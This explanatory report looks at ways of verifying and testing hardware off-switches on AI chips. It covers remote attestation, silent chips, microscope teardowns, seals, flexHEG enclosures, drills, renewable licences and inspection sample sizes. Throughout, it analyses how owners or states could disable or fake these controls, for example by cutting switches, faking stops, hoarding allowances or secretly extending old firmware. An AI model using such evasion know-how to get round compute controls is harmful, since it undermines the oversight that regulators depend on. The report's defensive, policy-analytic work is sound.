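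To check that every chip with the feature has answered, the authority needs a list of all the chips that should answer, which no chip can supply. Suppose a manufacturer sold 100,000 chips with the feature and 96,500 answer. The authority can tell that 3,500 are missing only because the manufacturer kept count. If it relied on owners' lists, an owner could omit chips and every listed chip would pass. IAPS recommends a central registry and compares remote attestation to the registers that mobile networks use to reject stolen phones. Unlike a stolen-phone register, which needs to list only the phones that someone has reported, a register of off-switches would have to list every chip.

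The count would start with large gaps. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Older chips may also lack the necessary functions. TRT World reported in December 2025 that Nvidia expected to introduce its location software on the Blackwell generation, which has expanded attestation, and was still exploring support for the two previous generations. Baker and colleagues treat known and hidden data centres as separate verification problems. Remote checks help mainly with the known ones, because owners can avoid the checks by keeping their chips off the network.

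### What silence can mean

A remote check needs the owner's cooperation. IAPS says its proposal would let owners make location claims that others can verify, but would not let anyone monitor chips without the owner's involvement. O'Gara and colleagues expect such evidence to reduce the burden of complying with export controls, which gives honest owners some reason to take part. But any owner can stop responding, and a chip can also go silent without wrongdoing, so a silent chip may be in a warehouse, broken, deliberately offline or altered.

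Someone other than the owner may have caused the silence. The monitoring software through which Lava found the B300s had a flaw, since fixed, that let an outsider crash it without a password. An authority relying on that software could have lost contact with a whole site even if the owner had done nothing.

Silence alone is weak evidence of tampering, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, of 10,000 chips, 500 are silent in a given month for innocent reasons and owners have altered another 50. If all 50 altered chips also go silent, they make up 9% of the 550 silent chips. But an owner who has disconnected the switch would want the chip to keep answering. If only 10 of the altered chips go silent, they make up 2% of the 510 silent chips, and the other 40 pass.

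IAPS counts chips that never report, or that stop reporting, as suspicious and worth investigating. This is a sensible way to decide where to look first, but it falls well short of verification, which Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* defines as determining "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has violated the controls. Baker and colleagues mention a stricter rule, that an authority could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Such a rule would make silence itself an offence, and it would be unfair to the owner of a broken chip unless it included a way to show that the chip was broken.

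Another option is to make the chip's operation depend on responding to location checks. IAPS mentions region locking, which disables or limits a chip if nobody can verify its location, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists geofencing, which limits what a chip does inside and outside set boundaries. If such a lock worked, a chip that didn't respond would soon stop working, so the reason it didn't respond would matter less. But the lock, like a renewable licence, would not be a dormant feature.

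While the feature stays dormant, a counter in the silicon that records running hours could help distinguish between some explanations for a chip's loss of contact. A chip that spent six months in a warehouse should return with the same count as before. If the count had risen by 4,000 hours, the chip had been running for most of that time. The counter couldn't show what the owner had done to the switch, and a chip that stayed in its box might have been altered with the power off. But the count would give an inspector a reason to choose one chip over another.

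## What can physical inspection prove?

An inspector who opens a server might find a disconnected switch that passed every remote check. The chances depend partly on when the tampering happened. At the factory, an analyst can compare a chip with its approved design. But a match there is no evidence about what the owner did two years later, so the inspector also needs something that would show later interference, such as a broken seal or a gap in the records.

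### At the factory

A chip factory, or foundry, prints circuits onto silicon layer by layer, using a stencil called a mask for each layer. To check a finished chip, an analyst strips it down with chemicals and grinding, which destroys it, then photographs it with a scanning electron microscope and compares the pictures with the design files. In an interview with COMPAMED, a trade fair for medical-technology suppliers, Steffen Becker of Ruhr University Bochum said that the procedure is so expensive that it is worthwhile only when there is already a concrete suspicion. A better microscope alone would cost millions of dollars.

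Becker also said that checking a few randomly chosen chips can rule out alterations in the rest of a production batch with high probability. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They point out that nobody knows how to prove that two advanced chips are identical, so even dozens of clean samples can't guarantee that the others are clean.

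The disagreement is mostly about what kind of alteration to expect. A change to a mask appears on every chip the foundry prints with it, so inspecting a single chip could reveal it, but a change to individual chips shows up only if the sample includes one of them. Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection can still seriously constrain someone who has to alter a lot of hardware, such as an owner who wants to rid a whole cluster of its off-switches. Comparing a chip with its design files also doesn't check what the factory writes into it afterwards, such as its keys, firmware and fuse settings.

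Ideally an inspector would image every chip in full and return it in working order. According to Harack and colleagues, no known technique can do this for a leading chip, which has tens of billions of transistors spread across dozens of layers. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of the two main candidates. Detailed X-ray imaging has so far required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, and infrared imaging can't resolve fine enough detail. So for now an inspector can't fully examine a chip's circuits without ruining the chip.

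### How well does comparing images with designs work?

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes a controlled test that Becker, Endres Puschner and colleagues presented in 2023. One of them, Thorben Moos, had designed chips that a foundry made in four process generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). The team couldn't build alterations into finished chips, so Moos altered the design files, which creates the same kind of mismatch between chip and design. The people searching for the changes did not know what they were or where to find them.

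The researchers took several thousand pictures of the chips' lowest layers. The image of the 65 nm chip alone combines 4,225 of them. Software then compared each standard cell, a ready-made group of transistors that performs a simple logical operation, with the cell in the design file. It found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

Becker told COMPAMED that the method found every cell Moos had added. Becker considers adding cells the most likely way to insert a hardware Trojan (a malicious change to a chip's circuits). The method missed three cells that Moos had replaced with others, all on the smallest chip. Dorschel and colleagues later tried a new method on the same images and compared results for the 24 replaced cells.

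| Process | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by the 2026 method | False alarms, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method looks at vias, the vertical connections between layers, which show up as bright spots in the images. It derives each cell type's typical via pattern from 50 examples, then flags any cell that fits another type better than the one specified in the design. It found the three missed changes without a better microscope. The result at 65 nm was weak because the software classified bright blemishes in the images as vias. Analysing the 28 nm chip took roughly a day on a laptop, plus two to four hours of manual review, so most of the expense is in preparing and photographing the chip.

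Dorschel and colleagues also found that some cells with different functions have identical via patterns, so sharper pictures of this kind wouldn't tell them apart. They compared pairs of cells that have the same width but different functions, and scored each pair from 0 to 1 by the share of vias that match. The average was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 for 28 nm. Five pairs at 28 nm scored 1, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nm. In nearly all of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. Special imaging that shows how the factory treated the silicon might distinguish some of these cells, but covering a whole chip that way would be costly.

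To show the risk, the researchers designed, but did not manufacture, a small processor in which two such swaps at 28 nm gave every program full privileges. An off-switch could presumably fail in the same way, since one reversed signal might turn "stop" into "run". Leaving the nine lookalike cell types out of the 28 nm design would make such swaps visible, and it increased the design's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but the design would no longer contain a lookalike for it to replace.

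These results only partly apply to current AI chips. Leading accelerators have much smaller structures than the 28 nm chip. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to distinguish as structures shrink, although they studied only one 28 nm library. Samples also become harder to prepare. Fraunhofer EMFT's *Project SyPASS*, which recovers layouts from security chips, describes structures and layers thinner than 10 nm as a particular challenge.

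Chip size is another obstacle. The 2023 test raised roughly one false alarm per 3,000 cells, so at that rate a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000. Inspecting only the off-switch would be easier. One of Petrie's security blocks contains fewer than 10,000 logic gates, which would mean about three false alarms, but the inspector would have to know where the block is and check its connections to the rest of the chip.

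A more basic limitation is that the experiment imitated changes made before or during manufacture. An owner can't swap cells in a finished chip, and would more likely cut or join wires. The pictures covered only the lowest layers, so they could miss a cut higher up. The result of 37 out of 40 is therefore a poor guide to how often an inspector would find an owner's tampering.

Putting the governance feature on a simpler chip could make it easier to inspect. Harack and colleagues note that analysts can reliably image chips with much larger structures and a single layer, though such chips perform worse. A separate governance processor might still perform well enough at 40 nm, and the 2023 test found every change in chips at that size and above. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying governance processors from several manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and comparing the outputs,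 which requires no microscope. With three processors, the system could use the majority output if one had been altered. Neither option makes a separate governance processor harder to detach.

### Custody records, seals and cameras

Once the chip leaves the factory, a custody record can list who held it and when, provided inspectors can recognise the chip at each handover. They could identify it by a private key inside the chip, but Harack and colleagues mention that adhesive glitter and a photograph may be enough, because the random pattern is hard to reproduce. Inspectors can use the record to detect a missing chip, a substitute or an unexplained delay, but not to find out what a lawful holder did to the chip while they had it. If a chip spends a few weeks in transit and five years with its owner, the record therefore can't rule out tampering by the owner during nearly all of that time.

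Seals and cameras can provide evidence of physical tampering during some of those five years. Petrie and Aarne think the tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock video used to monitor nuclear materials would be fairly simple to adapt, and data centres typically have cameras already. A seal on a server shows whether someone has opened it, and video may show who and when. Neither reveals a firmware change that arrived over the network, an activation order that the owner blocked, or a switch that was faulty before the seal was applied.

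Someone also has to review the evidence, and one camera running for five years records about 43,800 hours of video. Harack and colleagues warn that camera and sensor feeds also introduce their own vulnerabilities. Petrie and Aarne say that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seal designs, but that doing so undetected on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators would probably be difficult. They recommend layering several kinds of protection.

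A broken seal doesn't show what someone did inside. A technician may have replaced a faulty part and forgotten to report it. The inspector could send the chip for teardown, which might expose a cut connection but would destroy the chip even if its owner was honest. It would be sensible to use broken seals to choose which chips to tear down.

### The flexHEG enclosure

The flexHEG design uses an electronic alarm in place of a seal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a single enclosure that holds the accelerator, its memory and a guarantee processor that monitors the accelerator. The guarantee processor checks the data that passes through it, and can also encrypt that data and sign statements about what the accelerator has done.

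The enclosure wall could contain a fine mesh of conducting wire. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, and a circuit detects the change. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and abnormal voltages or temperatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading many sensors around the enclosure, each able to trigger the tamper response, so that an attacker can't succeed by defeating just one.

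When the circuit detects an attack, it erases the secrets on both chips, including the private key for signing statements. Anyone who later asks for a signed statement will not get a valid one, so a break-in can be noticed remotely, unlike an ordinary broken seal. For the same purpose, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that someone investigate when it stops.

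Erasing the key doesn't necessarily stop the accelerator from computing, and an owner who only wanted to remove an off-switch might willingly give up the ability to sign statements. The design therefore includes an option to disable the chip permanently. The alarm could blow many microscopic fuses across the chip or discharge capacitors to burn out important circuits. Designers would have to build in the fuses from the start, but they could add the capacitors to existing products. Petrie and colleagues keep the alarm separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. That should reassure owners who fear sabotage, but it also prevents the authority from using this mechanism as its off-switch.

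The sensors need a battery to keep working when the server has no power, which could be a problem over five years. If the alarm treated a flat battery as an attack, it could destroy a chip that had only sat in a warehouse. If it ignored a flat battery, an owner could wait for the battery to run down before tampering. A key derived from the enclosure itself needs no battery, but generating it might take seconds, which could be long enough for some attacks to finish, whereas active sensors respond in closer to a millisecond.

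Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, and that the cost of defeating each additional device is hard to estimate. In April 2025, they counted four devices on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG to withstand even states, which is still a goal, and they accept that early versions may be less secure.

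### Heat, cables and repairs

An enclosure for an AI accelerator has to release much more heat than the four devices, which protect cryptographic processors. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the enclosure's wall passes between the chip and its cooling plate, the wall must be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the wall surrounds both, it has to let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any direct line into the enclosure, or a sealed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second loop outside. They present both as ideas to develop.

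Data also has to pass through the wall. An attacker could read or change any data that travels unprotected outside it, so the system should encrypt that traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimated how much computation this encryption would require for an H100, as a share of the chip's computing power.

| Connection | Data per second | Share of computing power needed to encrypt it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | about 3,000 GB | about 11% |
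| Fast links to other accelerators | 900 GB | about 3% |
| Link to the wider network | 128 GB | about 0.5% |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits might reduce the overhead, but they show why the memory should be inside the enclosure. Enclosing several accelerators together would also put some of the fast links inside. The enclosure would be quicker to design too, because it wouldn't have to fit tightly around a particular chip. At the extreme, it could be a whole data centre.

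The more accelerators an enclosure holds, the harder it is to keep closed. Suppose, for illustration, that each accelerator has a 5% chance per year of needing a repair. The chance of going five years without a repair is then 77% for a single accelerator, 13% for a server with eight, and about one in 100 million for a rack of 72. Someone would have to open the rack, replace it or let it run with some of its chips broken. Petrie and Aarne favour including spare accelerators, much as solid-state drives include spare memory, although this is harder in networks such as Google's, where one failed chip disrupts the routing. An attacker who gets into a large enclosure also gains access to many accelerators at once.

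### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Ansari's standard for states is that tampering should leave evidence an inspector can find. Ansari bases this standard on nuclear safeguards and prefers it to trying to make tampering impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency can't physically prevent a government from diverting nuclear material, but its inspections are meant to make detection likely enough to deter the government from trying.

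There is a strong case for making chips tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. A tamper-proof chip would have to withstand everything a state laboratory could try over five years, while a tamper-evident one only has to keep some trace of tampering that the laboratory can't remove from thousands of chips.

The standard assumes that someone will see the evidence. A state might own 20,000 accelerators, disable the off-switches on 8,000 of them in year 2, and turn inspectors away in year 4. All 8,000 seals may be broken, but the authority would know only that the state refused. A state that had altered nothing might also refuse because, as Harack and colleagues observe, a military that depends on its chips will not want outsiders to know where they all are. Refusal is therefore ambiguous evidence of tampering, as is a chip's failure to respond.

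Inspectors can gather some evidence without entering the building. Harack and colleagues describe "liveness pings", in which hardware answers a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, leaving little time to alter it unnoticed. They also propose monitoring hardware in a way that conceals its exact location, which would remove one honest reason for refusing. Both ideas work only if the state keeps responding and has not copied the keys. To rule out copying, inspectors might need to watch the installation.

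The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weaker on timing. Diverted nuclear material usually needs further work before it becomes a weapon, which may give other governments time to respond, whereas an accelerator with a disabled off-switch can be used immediately. However, the state gains nothing from the tampering until an activation order arrives, so an inspector who finds it before then, for example in year 3, has found it in time. If the first inspection happens after the order, even excellent evidence may come too late to stop the computation.

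A state might also tamper openly. It could leave every seal intact for five years, then break them all on the day of the order. Petrie and Aarne want permanent disablement for this case, but they think a state could probably defeat the enclosure.

Ansari's standard therefore suits a state that admits inspectors and has something to lose if they find damage. Against a state that would openly defy an order, inspection needs some leverage over the chips themselves. For example, Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing an accelerator's licence only after auditors have received evidence of compliance. If the state then turned inspectors away, its chips would eventually stop working, except those whose licence check it had already disabled.

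## Can the feature be tested in part, or kept running under a permissive rule?

Signed reports, seals and teardowns are ways to look for signs that someone has altered the off-switch, but none of them operates it. Before a real order, an authority could learn more by having the switch test itself, stopping a few randomly chosen chips for some minutes as a drill, slowing every chip slightly for a while, or keeping the mechanism running all the time under a rule that permits everything. Nobody seems to have published a trial of any of these on an AI chip's off-switch, so comparing them means reasoning from the designs.

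### Why effect needs a real restriction

In the earlier example, the chip's owner disconnected the off-switch from the arithmetic units in year 2. As long as the rule permits everything, that chip computes just as an intact one does, so the authority can't tell them apart by watching them run, no matter how many months it watches. The two chips behave differently only when the switch has to stop something.

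Even then, the owner can fake the result. From a distance, a chip that someone has idled by hand looks much like one stopped by its switch. Suppose 5% of chips have a disconnected switch, every intact chip stops when ordered to, and the authority sees a particular chip stop. If owners never fake a stop, that chip must be intact. If they fake half the stops on disconnected chips, the chance that this chip's switch is disconnected is still 2.6%. If they fake all of them, the chance is 5%, the same as before the drill.

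Remote checks can't solve this. An owner can prove remotely that a chip is computing by having it solve a hard problem in time, but can't prove that it was unable to compute. Somebody other than the owner therefore has to control the workload during a drill. An inspector could load a known program, confirm that it fails to run after the order, and then confirm that it runs again once the authority lifts the order.

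### What each option would test

Chipmakers already build self-tests into many circuits. For an off-switch, the test could supply a sample order, confirm that the switch accepts a genuine signature and rejects a false one, and check that its counter falls correctly. It could run every night with almost no overhead and would catch many of the faults that otherwise build up unnoticed. But it would normally leave out the last step, blocking the arithmetic units, because that interrupts the owner's work, and this is the step that fails in the disconnected chip. A designer could include it by blocking the units for a few microseconds and confirming that a test sum fails. That would actually restrict the chip, but the only evidence would be the chip's own report, which a dishonest owner might falsify. An honest owner has no reason to do so, which makes self-tests worthwhile against accidental failure.

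Slightly slowing the whole fleet would test every chip, and might reveal whole sites where the order did not get through. Slowing 20,000 chips by 1% for one day each quarter would lose 19,200 chip-hours a year, about 0.01% of their capacity. O'Gara and colleagues note that a restriction can also apply to only one capability, such as memory transfers. But normal variation between workloads could easily hide a 1% slowdown, and an owner could imitate one with a software setting. Also, unless a slowdown and a full stop use the same circuits, a successful slowdown is not good evidence that a full stop would work.

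Under a permissive rule, a mechanism such as the flexHEG guarantee processor would check every workload and approve it. Most of the mechanism would stay in use, but the authority wouldn't know whether it still could refuse a workload. The rule could instead permit everything except a harmless test program that the authority supplies. An inspector could occasionally run the program to see whether the mechanism blocks it, without stopping any real work. An owner might leave that one refusal intact and disable the rest, so the authority would have to keep changing the program and make it resemble ordinary work.

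| Option | Presence | Integrity | Effect | Reachability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-test | Yes, if the report is honest | The switch's own logic | Only if it briefly blocks real computing | No | Only chips that report |
| Drill on random chips | Yes | Rules out alterations that would have prevented this stop | Yes, if an inspector controls the workload | Yes, for the chosen chips | Depends on the list behind the sample |
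| Slight slowdown of all chips | Yes, if the slowdown is genuine | Partly | Of the slowdown, not of a full stop | Yes, for chips that respond | Shows which listed chips don't respond |
| Permissive rule with renewals | Yes, if renewal needs a key inside the mechanism | Firmware version, through attestation | Not until the mechanism refuses something | New rules can get in at each renewal | Only chips that renew |

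### What a drill costs

Suppose an owner has 20,000 chips and the authority stops 100 of them for 10 minutes each quarter. The direct loss is 100 × 10 × 4 = 4,000 chip-minutes a year, or about 67 chip-hours.

The real loss could be much larger, because chips in a big training run must keep exchanging results, and one stopped chip can hold up all the others. If a single job uses the whole fleet and the 100 halts happen at the same moment, each drill idles all 20,000 chips for 10 minutes, which adds up to about 13,300 chip-hours over a year. That is still under 0.01% of the fleet's annual capacity of 20,000 × 8,760 = 175.2 million chip-hours.

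If the halts came one after another, each would stall the whole job. The loss would be a hundred times as large, about 1.3 million chip-hours or 0.76% of capacity. Many owners would object, so the authority should stop the whole sample together. If the job then needs half an hour to reload its last saved state and repeat lost work, each drill takes 40 minutes, and the annual loss from stopping the sample together rises to 53,300 chip-hours, or 0.03% of capacity. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, that is $160,000 a year for a fleet that cost $600 million at $30,000 per chip.

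An authority could also remove the sampled chips and test them on its own equipment, so that the owner controls nothing during the drill. If each chip were gone for three days, the loss would be 28,800 chip-hours a year, provided the owner had spares to replace them. But a server often holds several accelerators, so the inspector might have to take the whole server. Testing a chip off-site can also confirm only that its switch works, not that an order would reach it inside the owner's data centre.

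A mechanism running under a permissive rule stops nothing, but it uses resources all year. Ansari calls it an open engineering question how much performance a chip would lose if all its data passed through a guarantee processor. If the fleet slowed by even 0.5%, it would lose 876,000 chip-hours a year, about 66 times the loss from the simultaneous ten-minute drills. Since drills would probably take less chip time, the reason to run a mechanism permanently has to be that it is harder to disable unnoticed.

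### Licences that renew automatically

A renewable licence is the simplest way to keep a restriction in use without restricting honest owners. Researchers at CNAS and RAND, a US research organisation, proposed a version called Offline Licensing in 2024. In the RAND version, as O'Gara and colleagues describe it, a licence states how much work the chip may do, a meter counts that work, and a throttling action limits the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory.

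When a licence expires, the chip shuts down or slows down. Ansari puts the reduced speed in the RAND proposal at 1% of normal performance. At that speed, a fleet of 20,000 chips could still do the work of 200, which is too little for frontier training but enough to keep the machines answering checks and requesting new licences.

In Petrie's firmware version, the whole chip has one allowance, which falls with every clock cycle. Each licence contains a serial number instead of a response to a fresh nonce, and the chip permanently records that number so the licence can't be reused.

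Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running continuously at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under a week, so five years would take about 270 licences. If the chip blew one fuse to record each licence, it could run out of fuses, because Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits are unused. Petrie suggests making each licence larger. With one licence per quarter, 20 bits would cover five years, but the regulator would have to wait up to three months for a refusal to take effect.

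Approval could be automatic nearly all the time. Petrie expects owners to automate most of the reporting and licence entry, and argues that they would prefer this to a system that gave regulators remote access to their chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) likewise suggests granting renewals automatically in normal conditions and refusing them in high-risk ones, such as when a chip has moved to a prohibited country or come under new export controls. For most owners, this would amount to a permissive rule that lasts until the next renewal. The authority could end it by no longer issuing licences, without sending an activation order.

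Petrie and colleagues call refusing to renew a licence the only reliable remote off-switch, since an owner can block a stop signal. Regular renewal also reveals faults early, an advantage they don't discuss. A fault in the licence check is likely to stop the chip, and the owner will then complain the same day. If the authority loses a signing key or lets a server fail, it will find out within one renewal period. With a dormant switch, it could lose the key in year 2 and not notice until it tried to send the order in year 5.

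### Catching a chip that runs without a licence

Renewals also let the authority compare a chip's licence record with its activity. Suppose 20,000 chips normally renew every week, and 300 of them stop. The owner says they are in storage. If an inspector then finds one of them computing long after its last licence should have expired, the inspector can conclude, without opening the chip, that the licence check has failed or someone has disabled it.

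The authority must still be able to detect that the chip is running. Cloud companies keep records of the chip-hours they sell, and Ansari notes that data centres already meter their electricity. But 300 chips are only 1.5% of this fleet, so a meter for the whole site could easily miss them. Meters on individual servers would be more useful. A smuggler who had disabled the licence check could run unlicensed chips in an undeclared building and avoid all of this monitoring.

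A careful owner who disabled the licence check in year 2 could keep requesting and using a licence every week, so that the records looked normal, until the authority refused one. Renewals alone would not expose the tampering. The authority would have to run what amounts to a drill, occasionally withholding licences from a few chips and having an inspector watch what happened.

The meter can also be checked against billing records. If a cloud company has billed a customer for 700 hours on a chip in a month and the chip's meter shows only 70 hours of work, the meter may no longer be measuring the computing units. The customer may instead have left the chip idle for most of the month, and a power reading would help to tell which happened. This comparison tests only the half of the mechanism that measures work, so it would miss the tampering if the owner had cut only the half that restricts it.

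Restarts are also useful for testing Petrie's embedded off-switch, which needs a new licence whenever the power has been off. Every restart for maintenance therefore puts the restriction into effect briefly, with little extra disruption for the owner. An inspector who was present could test it by trying to run a program before supplying the licence. Petrie does not suggest using restarts this way, but the design would need no changes.

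### The three-month update in flexHEG

In the flexHEG design, the firmware itself can expire. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a guarantee processor that must install an update every three months or block the accelerator. The interval is programmable, so the authority could shorten it in a crisis. Each update could contain the same permissive rule until one contains a restriction. The owner would then have to install that update or lose use of the chip.

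If chips reach their update dates at a steady rate over the three months, the average chip keeps running under the old rule for about 45 days after the authority releases a stricter one, and the last chips for about 90. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to shorten this delay without replacing the firmware more often. Each chip would need a new licence at short intervals, and each licence would specify the lowest firmware version it works with. With weekly licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for at most a week, as long as they had no licences in reserve.

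Reserves of unused allowance are a problem for any such scheme. If the chip measures its allowance in clock cycles, an owner can save it up by leaving the chip idle. A three-month allowance lasts six months if the chip runs half the time. Petrie and Aarne suggest that this could be addressed with usage reports, or with a secure clock that counts calendar time even when the chip is idle.

Several governments might have to sign each update. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a setting within an agreed range could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. If the parties included the stop as a setting in the permissive firmware from the start, they could impose it later with fewer signatures. A cautious buyer would presumably notice this and object.

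*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG series, raises a related danger.

If one or two signatures can extend the life of old firmware, a government among the approvers could agree to a stricter update and then secretly extend the permissive version in its own data centres. Those chips would keep running under a valid signature, without any tampering. The remedies in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* include having chips attest which version they run, and keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the device can't sign two conflicting extensions.

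### Would anyone buy such a chip?

If a chip needs regular permission to run, its governance feature is always active, and buyers may refuse the chip for that reason. China's reaction to the H20 suggests that some would refuse even a chip they only suspected of having such a feature. A licence could also stop an honest owner's chips because of somebody else's mistake. This raises f, the chance of a false stop, and gives honest owners more reason to tamper.

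Petrie and colleagues propose softening the licence requirement with a baseline ruleset, a minimum set of uses that the chip always allows, even without a licence. It might cover small clusters, or specific models that the authorities have signed as safe. If the signed list included most popular models, many chips that only run finished models would never need a licence, and owners would apply for one mainly to develop new models. But the authority could not force owners to update the baseline, so any loophole in it might be permanent. Petrie and Aarne add that it is hard to decide how much the baseline should allow, since a generous one leaves little to govern and a very small one gives owners almost no protection.

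If buyers openly reject the licensed version, the government learns this before delivery and can decide whether to sell the chips anyway. A government that sells 100,000 chips with dormant switches may believe it can stop them when it can't. Learning of a refusal early does little for the chipmaker, which would still lose any buyer with a good alternative supplier.

### Outages and stolen keys

If chips need regular permission to run, a failure at the authority can stop all of them. The usual protection is to renew licences well before they expire. Suppose each licence is valid for v days from issue and the chip gets a new one every r days. When renewals stop, for whatever reason, each chip has between v − r and v days left. With v = 14 and r = 7, an outage of less than a week stops no chips, but each chip also keeps running for one to two weeks after a deliberate refusal. Each extra day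 of protection against outages adds a day to the minimum delay after a refusal.

An authority could reduce that delay by also sending a direct stop order. Chips that received it would stop at once, and those whose owners blocked it would stop when their licences ran out. The order would bring back the risk of false stops from a stolen key, so it might need more signatures than a renewal.

For isolated data centres, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, so that licences can enter but nothing can leave through them. A diode would suit licences that rely on dates or serial numbers, but it would not be enough for Petrie's embedded off-switch, which has to send out a fresh nonce for each licence.

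Sharing the signing power among several parties helps against both loss and theft. Suppose any three of five approvers can sign a renewal, and each has a 5% chance of being unable to sign in a given period. If their failures are independent, the chance that fewer than three can sign is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single approver and 23% if all five had to sign. If a thief has an independent 2% chance of stealing each key, the chance of getting three or more is about 0.008%. But the approvers might use the same software, and then one flaw could affect them all. Any three approvers could also stop every chip by refusing to sign, so buyers would want to know who the approvers were.

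### Does testing teach owners how to evade?

An owner who has never seen a genuine order can't be sure that a disabled switch will stay disabled. Each test may reduce that doubt, and the earlier cost example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a tampering method has a 40% chance of working, on all the owner's chips or on none, and an order has a 10% chance of coming. With $30,000 at stake per chip, the expected gain is $1,200. If tampering costs $500 and carries a 3% chance of a $30,000 penalty, the expected cost is $1,400, so the owner leaves the chips alone. Now suppose the owner can first test whether the method works. If it does, which has a 40% chance, the expected gain rises to $3,000 and tampering pays, leaving aside the cost of the trial.

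The four options give owners different amounts of opportunity to practise tampering. Self-tests reveal little about a real order. A slowdown of the whole fleet lets every owner practise on every chip at once. A renewable licence gives the most opportunity, since an owner can let it lapse on a spare chip at any time.

Random drills give an owner much less opportunity to test tampering. If the authority picks 100 of 20,000 chips each quarter, an owner who has altered ten chips will wait about five years on average for it to pick one. If an inspector controls the workload, a successful trial also exposes the owner, because the inspector sees the altered chip keep computing. But in an unsupervised drill, the owner can report that the chip stopped, keep it running out of sight, and learn that the method works.

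Leaving the switch untested has a drawback too, because the authority is then as unsure as the owner whether it works. The owner's doubt deters tampering only while the owner thinks the switch might work, and after several years without a test, a well-informed owner may conclude that it probably doesn't. Testing is also the only way to find out whether a bad production batch has left thousands of switches broken.

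As a compromise, the authority could test part of the mechanism and hold the rest back. If each chip had several designs of security block, as Petrie suggests, the authority could use one design in drills and keep another for a real order. An owner who had learned to defeat the tested blocks would then still face some that nobody had seen operate. The reserved blocks would have the same weakness as any dormant feature, and the authority would have to decide how much to trust them. It could reduce that uncertainty by testing the reserved blocks, but only on chips it had taken to its own bench and did not intend to return.

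## How many chips must be checked, and how often?

If an owner has disabled the off-switches on 200 of its 20,000 chips, a quarterly drill on 100 chips has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If the owner has disabled only 20, the chance is about 10%. Nuclear inspectors, who can't measure every item in a store, use a sample-size formula that also works for chips. How often to check is harder to settle, because it depends on whether switches fail by accident or the owner disables them. The fleet sizes, failure rates and penalties below are illustrative, not estimates.

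### The size of one sample

Suppose an owner has altered M of N chips, and an inspector checks n chips at random. Each altered chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so it escapes with a chance of 1 − n/N. All M escape with a chance of about (1 − n/N)^M. If b is the chance of missing all of them that the authority will accept, the inspector needs

n ≈ N × (1 − b^(1/M))

IAEA (1982) gives this formula in a statistical manual for inspectors and always rounds the result up. In one of its examples, a store holds 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium each, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing if 1,500 kg is missing. Someone would have to empty at least 75 items to take that much, and the formula then gives 470 items to check. The formula is an approximation, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact answer is at most three checks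 lower in every case that matters for nuclear safeguards.

For a fleet of 100,000 chips, the formula gives these numbers:

| Altered chips | Share of fleet | Checks for a 5% chance of missing all | Checks for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 30 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 300 (299.1 before rounding) | 460 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,952 | 4,501 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25,887 | 36,905 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 | 99,000 |

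The size of the fleet hardly affects how many chips must be checked, as long as the number of altered chips is fairly large. If 1% are altered, keeping the chance of missing all of them to 5% takes about 300 checks in a fleet of a million chips and 259 in a fleet of 1,000. Dividing three by the altered share gives the approximate number of checks needed.

The authority therefore has to decide how many altered chips would be dangerous. Petrie's off-switch is meant to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and 30 checks would probably expose tampering on that scale. Other threats need far fewer chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) points out that an owner might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful AI model from a protected system. Sampling would not help much in that case, since the inspector would have to check 95% of the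 fleet to have a 95% chance of finding the device.

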